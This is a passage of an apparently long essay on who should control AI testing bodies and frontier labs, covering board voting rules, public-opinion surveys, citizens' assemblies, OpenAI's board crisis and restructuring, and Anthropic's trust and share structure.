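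For the 11-seat board, the voting rules might look like this:

| Decision | Votes needed | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten or update a test | 6 | Labs get 30 days to comment and can appeal |
| Loosen or repeal a safety rule | 8, including 5 independents | The board publishes its reasons |
| Change the levy | 8 | A regulator approves, and the change starts with the next five-year period |
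| Change the purpose, the seats, the way members are appointed or this table | 8, including 5 independents, in two votes a year apart | The legislature or regulator that wrote the charter approves |

The six independents, the government and the open-source developer can reach eight votes without the labs, so the labs cannot veto any of these decisions. The labs also cannot loosen a rule unless five independents agree, even if the government and the open-source developer side with the labs. The year between the two votes on a charter change gives journalists, legislators and rival labs time to notice the change and object.

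The vote required in the last row must also apply to changing that requirement. If the charter required eight votes to change the seats but only six to change the voting rules, six members could lower the first requirement to six and then change the seats at the same meeting.

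## Testing whether the governed and the public accept the body

A testing body can follow every rule in its charter and still fail because labs are slow to submit models or because people outside the industry don't believe its results. Both are problems of legitimacy, which researchers measure in several ways. Each measure can mislead when used alone.

### What people say and what members do

The simplest method is to ask people how much confidence they have in an institution. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) asked "How much confidence do you personally have in the UN?" on a scale from 0 to 10. They avoided asking whether the UN was democratic or effective because they wanted to test whether those qualities caused the confidence. In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different descriptions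 of an institution and then ask every group the same question. If the average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference.

A lab may submit every model only because the law would otherwise stop it from selling them, so compliance alone doesn't show that the lab accepts the body. Compliance is better evidence of acceptance when a lab would profit from breaking the rule even after paying the likely fine. Fear of the fine can't then explain why the lab obeys, though fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity still could.

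Membership is evidence of acceptance only where members can leave. The law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, for example. Departures are also hard to interpret. Greenpeace left the Forest Stewardship Council because it thought the scheme protected forests too little, whereas a lab might leave a testing body because the tests were too hard.

Labs and the public may judge the same body very differently because they see different parts of it. A lab knows how long the tests take, whether the staff keep secrets and whether a rival was treated more leniently. Most other people know only what they see in the news. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 American adults that included a question about a dispute over one of Anthropic's models. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model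 is safe", 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

Some scholars judge whether an institution deserves to be accepted, rather than measuring public opinion of it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six ways of governing AI partly on whether they give reasons that the people they bind could reasonably accept. He rated the American regulator of medical devices "adequate" because experts can review the evidence for each device, and the software that scores criminal defendants for American judges "strained" because its maker keeps the method secret. Rost made all the ratings himself and says another analyst could disagree on borderline cases. A designer can use a checklist like his before anyone has heard of the new body, when a poll would be nearly useless.

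### Who decides and how well it turns out

Dellmuth and her colleagues surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Some people rated their confidence in an institution straight away. The others first read one favourable sentence about it, such as that the UN "holds its meetings about military conflicts in public". About 820 people read each of the six types of sentence, and every type raised confidence by a statistically significant amount.

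| What the sentence described | Gain on the 0 to 10 scale |
|---|---|
| Process: open decision-making | 0.425 |
| Process: efficient decision-making | 0.460 |
| Process: an equal say in decisions | 0.256 |
| Results: effects on democracy within countries | 0.528 |
| Results: effective problem-solving | 0.368 |
| Results: an equal share of the benefits | 0.383 |

The three sentences about process raised confidence by 0.38 on average and the three about results by 0.43, so neither kind clearly matters more. The largest gain is about as big as the difference between confidence in the UN Security Council and in the International Monetary Fund among people who read none of the sentences.

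The sentence about an equal say is the most relevant to who should control a body, and it had the smallest effect. People in the comparison group read nothing, so part of each gain may come from reading any pleasant sentence about an institution. But Dellmuth and colleagues point out that a single sentence probably has less effect than years of hearing about how an institution works.

The results also varied by subject. For the International Monetary Fund, every sentence raised confidence except the one about an equal say. On military conflict, only the two about democracy did, and on climate change none had a significant effect. Splitting the answers by subject leaves fewer for each, which makes real effects harder to detect, but the variation is still a good reason not to assume the figures apply to AI.

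Other work on international bodies also supports both sides. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson, who found that people see bodies as less legitimate when those bodies give powerful states special privileges such as vetoes. They also cite Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer, who found that involving civil society made people see environmental governance as more legitimate. But Martin Edwards found that opinions of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund mainly followed what people thought those bodies did for their own country's economy.

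Researchers ran three survey experiments in Germany and the United Kingdom, with 3,000 people each, to test whether good results can make up for a poor process in agreements to cut air pollution that crosses European borders. Telling people that an agreement would work well hardly changed their view of how governments had reached it, but people tolerated poor results less when the process was also poor. If the same is true of AI, a testing body with a fair and open process would keep more support after missing a dangerous model than one that the labs ran in private.

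Democratic Audit's *Why it's not just about the outcome* (2018) describes an experiment that bears more directly on who should hold board seats. The researchers invented commissions that ran projects for several local governments. They varied whether the members were directly elected, sent by the local governments or independent experts. They also varied whether the public could see the discussions and how far the project went over budget. People cared about democratic procedures regardless of how far the project went over budget.

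### Whom people trust to govern AI

Most Americans want somebody other than the labs to check AI, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question asked. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey from 2025, and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports one from October 2026. The table gives shortened versions of their questions and one of Verasight's.

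| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should create the rules? (several answers allowed) | The government 54%, companies working together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI systems before release? (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%, the government 48%, each company 37% |
| Navigator Research | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new federal agency 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none of those listed 17% |
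| Verasight | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety? | The government 49%, the companies 16%, not sure 35% |

Fifty-three percent want companies to write shared rules, but respondents could choose the government as well, so that figure doesn't show how many would accept a lab-run standards body without any public authority behind its rules. People were much more suspicious of the rules that AI companies had already proposed. When Verasight asked about those proposals, 43 percent thought they were "primarily designed to benefit the companies," 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent saw both motives equally, and the rest weren't sure.

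When poll questions make people choose between government and industry, the results don't show how many want both. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), nearly seven in ten of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia thought the government should do more to regulate AI "rather than the companies regulating themselves", including 61 percent of Republicans and 82 percent of Democrats. But Julie Durham, a Republican, told the paper that regulation has "got to be dual". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people in a September poll of 2,051 adults wanted companies and the government to manage AI together and doubted that companies would do it responsibly alone.

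The word "independent" attracts a lot of support. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Neither Quinnipiac's question nor Navigator Research's option of "independent experts" specifies who would choose the independent people. Many respondents might not call Thomas's outside board members independent if they knew the labs could veto them.

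The form of the question affects how much support British surveys find for AI regulation. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports polling for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, in which 89 percent supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In NatCen's survey, only 58 percent chose an independent regulator to oversee AI. The surveys come from different years, but the gap more likely arises because it is easier to support one proposal than to pick it over others. When YouGov asked Britons which rules would help prevent AI systems from going rogue, 61 percent favoured stricter government regulation of testing, 42 percent independent audits, and about a quarter self-regulation and voluntary codes.

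Americans want government rules on AI but doubt that the government can make them work. In MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74 percent of voters wanted a "bipartisan government agency" to regulate AI. But Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that 67 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and 59 percent had little or no confidence in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". People can consistently want an agency and expect the present government to run it badly, and the word "bipartisan" probably eased some of their worries.

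Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. Between 2024 and 2026, when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 to 74 percent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 percent. Because the parties moved in opposite directions, the national figure rose by only five points. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 67 percent disapproved of the president's handling of AI, but few thought either party would do better. A body whose members the president can replace at will is likely to lose the other party's trust after each election.

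Opinion abroad matters to a body that wants other countries to accept its results. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that a median of 55 percent of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, with the highest share in India and the lowest in Greece. *EU leads in trust as regulator amid global AI concern, Pew says* (Whitford, 2025) reports that more people trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. Trust in the United States also split along political lines. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the right trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent of those on the left (Pew Research Center, 2025). Many foreign voters would therefore distrust an American testing body from the start.

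### Ways to give the public a seat

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that a few executives and officials are deciding in private meetings how to govern AI, and that any better arrangement must be representative, transparent and accountable. These requirements leave open how to choose the public's representatives. The main options are to elect them or to draw them by lot for a citizens' assembly, in which ordinary people hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations.

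#### Elected representatives

Public elections for technical bodies can go badly. In 2000 ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, let internet users elect five of its directors. Of several hundred million users, about 76,000 activated their memberships and 34,000 voted. Registration drives signed up many voters in Germany and Japan. The European seat went to a spokesman for a German hackers' club, and the Asian seat went to a Fujitsu executive. ICANN abolished the elected seats in 2002.

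From 2009, Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies, but treated the result as binding only if 30 percent of active users took part. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed changes that included ending the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes, and the company made the changes anyway. Turnout was also low at the Co-operative Group, where 3 percent of members took part, because most people won't vote on something they rarely think about. A small organised group can win when turnout is low, but a high turnout threshold lets management ignore the result.

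#### Assemblies drawn by lot

Drawing names by lot largely solves the turnout problem and makes it hard for an organised group to fill the seats with its supporters. It also gives a voice to people whom no organisation represents, including most of those a future AI system might harm. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, which the constitution almost entirely banned. The government held a referendum the next year, and 66 percent of voters agreed to lift the ban.

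Critics object that ordinary people can't judge technical questions. The usual reply is that assembly members have time to learn. In 2004 British Columbia gave 160 randomly chosen citizens most of a year to study voting systems, and they chose one by 146 votes to 7. Testing frontier models is harder than comparing voting systems, and even specialists disagree about how to do it. An assembly could still leave the design of the tests to the staff and decide how much delay to accept to reduce a risk, which is a question about values.

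People who accept an invitation may also differ from those who decline. The organisers of Britain's climate assembly in 2020 wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people offered to take part. They then picked 110 who together matched the population in age, education, region and views on climate change, among other things. This method corrects only for the traits that organisers measure, so people who like meetings, for example, may still be overrepresented.

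An assembly can also be captured through its agenda, because whoever picks the question and the expert witnesses can steer it without bribing anybody. As a partial remedy, the German-speaking region of Belgium has a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn by lot, that chooses the topics for its assemblies. The region's parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. An AI tester could copy both rules and let labs and their critics each choose some of the witnesses.

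The harder problem is getting those in power to act on an assembly's recommendations. In 2024 Belgium's national panel of 60 residents gave ministers recommendations on AI, which the ministers were free to ignore. Britain's data protection regulator made more use of the two citizens' juries it helped to run in 2019, which had 36 members in all. The jurors generally preferred accurate AI to explainable AI in healthcare, but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. The regulator later advised organisations to consider the setting when deciding how to explain an AI decision, though it might have done so without the juries.

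Perhaps the clearest case of public input changing a decision about AI is a 2023 online exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of their list overlapped with Anthropic's own. Researchers trained one model on each list, and the model with the public's principles did as well on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias. Anthropic later used the exercise to add one principle, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. However, the participants voted without meeting to discuss the principles, and Anthropic decided which of their ideas to use.

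For a body that tests frontier models, a panel drawn by lot seems better than elected seats, provided the board must respond publicly to the panel's recommendations by a deadline, because otherwise the panel would mostly make the body look democratic.

### Signs that a body is accepted

The best time to find out whether labs accept a body is after it rules against them. Suppose the body fails a model, the lab appeals and loses, and a rival releases a similar model during the six weeks of extra work the body requires. If the lab finishes the work anyway, although the likely fine for skipping it is smaller than the lost sales, and stays in the body when it could leave, it probably accepts the body's authority. Labs' voluntary reports of problems the body would not have found by itself are also good evidence.

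With the public, a single poll at the launch would mostly measure how people react to the description in the question. It would be better to run an experiment on the body itself, varying who appoints the board and whether the tests have caught anything dangerous. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n = 16σ² / δ²

where σ is how widely individual answers vary (their standard deviation) and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If answers on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 points and the designer cares about a difference of 0.3, each group needs 16 × 6.25 / 0.09, or about 1,100 people.

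The pollster should then repeat the same question every year, ask whether people have heard of the body, and ask about other institutions for comparison, because some people distrust every institution. Results for each party matter more than the average, because the parties' trust in the government moved so far in opposite directions. Confidence that survives a change of president or a serious accident is much stronger evidence of acceptance than a high score in a quiet year.

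Acceptance by the governed and the public doesn't show whether a body's tests work. By the 1990s, police officers were teaching D.A.R.E., a popular anti-drug course, in schools across the United States. Susan Ennett and three colleagues pooled eight evaluations of it in 1994 and found that it had almost no effect on drug use. An AI testing body that held open meetings could be just as popular even if its tests failed to identify dangerous models.

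A body can also achieve its goal and be unpopular. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised interest rates so sharply from 1979 that farmers blockaded its headquarters with tractors and builders mailed it unused timber. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, though unemployment reached its highest level since the 1930s. The governors' 14-year terms helped them wait out the anger. A testing body that delays a popular model may need to do the same, and staggered six-year terms would give its independent members some time.

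## Deciding who controls a single AI lab

By the time an outside tester sees a model, the lab has usually decided what to train, how much to spend on safety and which warnings to ignore. Whoever controls the lab controls those decisions, so the four powers matter inside a company too.

The people a lab affects want different things from it. Investors want its shares to rise. Staff often own shares too, but they also care about what they are building. Customers want cheap models that keep working the same way. Members of the public may be harmed by an accident even if they don't use the models, and they can also lose money. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), three experts discuss how an AI downturn could hurt people who own no AI shares.

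### Four ways to control a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. The directors may delay a product for safety reasons if they think the delay is good for the company in the long run, and courts rarely overrule such decisions. But shareholders who disagree can replace the directors.

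Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

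This duty is weaker than it sounds. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they need 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic's offer price in November was $83 (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, which a group of determined small investors could jointly own. They would probably lose, because a Delaware court accepts any balance struck by informed directors with no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Someone harmed by a model who owns no shares can't sue under this law.

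A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, started as one in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, though few outsiders knew until August 2025. The status mostly protects directors who already want to put safety first.

A nonprofit can also hold the votes that choose a company's directors, as OpenAI's does. The nonprofit's own directors normally choose their successors. A trust can have a narrower role. Anthropic's trust holds a special share used mainly to elect some of the company's directors, while investors hold the shares that earn money.

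| Power | Ordinary company | OpenAI since October 2025 | Anthropic since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the founding rules | Founders and early investors | The company, under conditions from two state attorneys general | The company |
| Appoint and remove the board | Shareholders | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | A trust elects the majority, and the founders' special share normally decides the rest |
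| Supply the money | Investors and customers | Investors and customers | Customers and investors, several of which are also suppliers |
| Change the rules later | The board proposes and shareholders vote | The company and the Foundation, which must warn an attorney general of major changes | The board proposes and the founders' share normally carries the vote, with separate rules for the trust |

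### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company to raise money from investors, and capped their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled that company. By 2023 Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive and a fellow director. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, according to Fortune (2026). Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), and most of the directors who had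 dismissed him left the board.

It is unclear how much the dismissal had to do with safety. According to Fortune, safety concerns were reportedly part of the reason. But a law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI's new board concluded that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about product safety, had caused the dismissal. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to dismiss him.

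The episode is much better evidence about power. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned their decision, but they had no way to keep the company running without him. Staff could leave for Microsoft, which already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on. A regulator can shut a reactor without worrying that the engineers will take it to a competitor, but staff who leave an AI lab can take much of what makes it valuable with them.

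The directors made their position worse by giving staff almost no explanation and going through two interim chief executives in three days. They might have held out longer with a successor ready and reasons they could publish. They might still have lost, because most of the staff stood to gain financially from Altman's return and many also admired him.

### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and can go to court if one gives up its assets improperly. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

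OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on investors' profits.

The attorneys general set conditions before agreeing not to oppose the plan. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve as a director. The company must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major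 changes to its governance.

These conditions go well beyond the duty of directors at an ordinary public benefit corporation, who may weigh profit against safety. Two elected officials negotiated the conditions and can try to enforce them, whereas a lab that writes its own charter is accountable mainly to itself.

The overlap between the two boards is the weak point. The conditions required only two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board, and allowed a year to comply. If the Foundation had eight directors, six could be voting on whether to dismiss themselves as company directors. Altman sits on both boards. The safety committee's power to stop a release is the most valuable condition because it doesn't depend on the company's directors, but the Foundation's board decides who serves on the committee.

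Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had donated tens of millions of dollars to it, sued on the grounds that Altman and others had betrayed its founding promise to work as a nonprofit for the public. According to Fortune, a jury ruled against him on May 18, 2026. That left the attorneys general of California and Delaware as the outsiders best placed to hold OpenAI to its commitments. But they are elected politicians with many other duties, and both could lose interest after an election.

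If OpenAI sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has, the Foundation could keep its right to choose the directors, but the effect on its power in practice is harder to predict. If the share price fell within minutes of a halted release, the board would face more pressure. However, staff could sell their shares at any time, and those who had already sold would have less reason to fight a delay.

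### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, three years before the crisis there, and designed a different check. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a special class of shares, Class T, that let trustees elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising enough money. The trustees also receive advance notice of some important decisions.

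Anthropic says its five trustees have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Existing trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's announcement of the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California supreme court judge. Recent additions include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic cited his experience of economic shocks as the reason for his appointment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports another appointment in October 2026 and expects the share listing to put growing pressure on the structure.

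The arrangement keeps investors from choosing the trustees, but it doesn't give the public a say either. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the other trustees decide whether they stay, so a trustee who annoys colleagues could lose the post quickly. Longer terms would make it easier to dissent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His criticism matters because trustees who can't judge a safety argument will have to rely on the company's staff to explain it.

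#### How many directors the trust elects

By 2026 Anthropic's board had seven seats, and the trust could fill four. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of October 7. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and investors had elected Yasmin Razavi. The seventh seat belonged to the trust and had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

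With the seat empty, the board could split three against three, and the chief executive would normally break the tie. The trust had the right to elect a majority, but the directors it had elected could not outvote the others. They had held an actual majority for only about a month before Kreps left, because Narasimhan joined in April. A trust that takes five months to fill a seat is not ready for a crisis like OpenAI's, in which the directors had four days. Kreps may have had a good reason to leave, and a careful search for a successor takes time, but the trust should keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve.

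#### What changed when Anthropic sold shares

In late 2026 Anthropic divided its common stock into five classes and offered only one to the public. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) also compares the design with that of the New York Times, where one family elects most of the directors.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, however many shares the company sells to others. Anthropic added this share after the first draft of the filing, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a lawyer's newsletter. The share has no expiry date, and a majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they can't agree, it follows the votes of the public shareholders, which would temporarily return power to investors.

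The trust and the founders can together elect every director. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To stop a dangerous release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with people who would overrule or dismiss Amodei, possibly within days.

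Suppliers could also put pressure on the board. Zinner reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers it financing, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Google bought about $10 billion, which halved the $20 billion in additional money that Anthropic could later request from it. Strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, but Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and it still had a great deal of influence over what happened in the week after the board fired Sam Altman.

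#### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. They planned for the required majority to grow as the trust gained power, because they expected to need fewer corrections later.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call this a "kill switch" and think it was a sensible precaution. They object to letting people who choose their own successors decide how much profit a company should give up for its mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever left an independent board, whose members picked their own replacements, in charge of the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Several American states responded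 by selling almost $1 billion of Unilever investments from their pension funds. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in those territories, so the board didn't get what it wanted even though investors had lost money.

This is a good argument against guardians whom nobody can remove, but it is weaker for an AI lab. Most of the harm in the Ben & Jerry's dispute fell on Unilever and its investors, while a reckless AI release could harm millions of people who own no shares. Shareholders are also most likely to use a switch that removes the trustees when they are angriest, which may be just after the trustees have stopped something profitable. A safer design would make the switch slow, for instance by requiring two votes held a year apart, so that a single blocked release could not trigger it.

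The present rule is less clear. When loops wrote in October, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and nothing in the company's charter let shareholders override the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the later share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few matters.

Requiring the employees' agreement could check the founders, since staff at a safety-minded lab may know about a danger before the trustees do. But OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board, and Anthropic's staff own shares too. If the trustees blocked a lucrative release, the staff might well side with management against them. Anthropic should publish the agreement in full, because outsiders otherwise have to trust a summary of the one document that determines how long the trust can survive a dispute.

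Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. But if the riskiest models arrive within a few years, the founders will still hold most of the power when Anthropic decides whether to release them.

### Labs that belong to somebody's company

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders negotiated for years for more independence, including a legal structure closer to a nonprofit's. Google ended the talks in 2021.

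Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so he can outvote all the other shareholders combined. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. xAI belongs to SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, and SpaceX's share sale concentrated power with Musk.

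A controlling founder has one advantage over a divided board. Zuckerberg could cancel a dangerous model immediately, and investors couldn't remove him for it. But if he wanted to release the model, no director could block him for long, because he could replace the director. Founder control makes a lab's safety depend on one person's judgment, and on whoever inherits or buys the shares. Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and accept a board majority that a trust elects, which is an improvement if the trust uses its powers.

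### Evidence that control changes conduct

Since 2024, labs have published frameworks that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 for each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

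The companies did especially badly on independent oversight. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 percent, and three companies that mentioned a similar role scored 25 percent. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors in the process. The frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

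These governance gaps are not hard to fix. The best scores on each governance criterion averaged 75 percent, compared with 39 percent for risk analysis, where the science is still young. Banks already have internal auditors, and a lab that wants one can copy how they do it.

Anthropic's first place fits the idea that a trust improves conduct, but one lab is a very small sample. Its founders cared about safety before they created the trust, which may explain both the trust and the score. OpenAI scored zero on the criterion for having a risk executive, even though a nonprofit controlled it. Stelling and colleagues graded documents, and they warn that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

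Companies can also weaken their frameworks, and some have done so without clearly explaining why. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its policy required the board to consult the trust before making changes, which gave people outside management a chance to object, but the company still dropped the promise. The trustees may have been persuaded that a lab that paused alone would only fall behind less careful rivals, and they could have been right.

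Competition limits what any governance structure can achieve. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing commits it to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe every lab as moving faster than any of them thinks is wise. Even a fully independent board would face this pressure, although it could push for rules that bind every lab.

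The law gives labs little reason to make their promises more precise. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a lab's own framework. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. A vague promise is also harder to break than an exact one, so the lab with the clearest framework takes the largest legal risk. A minimum standard for all labs would remove that disadvantage.

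Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged voluntary commitments by frontier labs to have the weakest institutional design. The evidence so far on how labs behave is consistent with this. Unusual ownership seems to lead a lab to write better policies and to give some people a right to object, but nobody has yet shown that it leads a lab to give up a profitable release.

### Worker, user or public ownership

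If investors and founders are the wrong people to control a lab, the obvious alternatives are the people who build its models, the people who use them and the people they might harm.

Workers have the best claim to control on grounds of knowledge, because they see test results first and would notice if managers were hiding a problem. They would also be harder to silence if they could elect directors. Users have a claim because a company that builds its business on one lab's model can't easily leave, and under Hansmann's theory such customers have a reason to own their supplier. The case for public ownership is that the government already answers to most of the people in its own country who would be hurt if something went wrong.

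The usual objection to control by employees or users is that they couldn't raise enough money. Legal 500 reports that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the time of its filing, and Zinner puts its proceeds from the November share sale at about $117 billion. To supply $117 billion, 5,000 employees would each have to contribute more than $23 million. Users are more numerous but harder to organise, and most would wait for somebody else to pay.

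Public money can pay for smaller models. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on a public supercomputer. It was useful for research, but it didn't come close to the best commercial models. A government that wanted to own a frontier lab would have to spend on the scale that investors do and defend that spending in every annual budget.

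Anthropic's own share sale weakens the money objection, though. Investors supplied $117 billion without getting control, because Anthropic had given the deciding votes to shares that earn nothing. It could in principle have given those votes to employees, users or a public body, but investors would probably have paid less. Most of the founders' wealth comes from Anthropic shares, so investors can expect them to care about the share price even though they have pledged 80 percent of their stakes to charity. A panel of users, by contrast, might care only about cheaper subscriptions.

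The harder objection is that people within each group want different things. A lab's researchers, salespeople and security staff would disagree about a six-month delay, and so would an employee with $20 million in shares and one who joined last week. Contractors who check the models' answers may have no shares. Users range from hospitals to people generating spam. Hansmann found that owners with such different interests tend to make slow or bad decisions. The Co-operative Group's members elected directors who couldn't judge a bank. Employees at least understand the business, but their shared interest in the lab's success is what worries outsiders.

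Public ownership requires deciding which official casts the vote. In August 2025 the American government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so taxpayers got a financial stake without much control. By contrast, two months earlier the government had let a Japanese company buy U.S. Steel on the condition that the president receive a "golden share", which cost almost nothing and gave him a veto over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters.

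A golden share in a lab could let its holder veto the release of a model that had failed an agreed safety test, and nothing else. This would need no public money and wouldn't require the government to manage researchers. But the government is also a customer and may want the model for its armed forces, so an independent regulator would be a safer holder than the president. The share should let its holder block a release but not force one.

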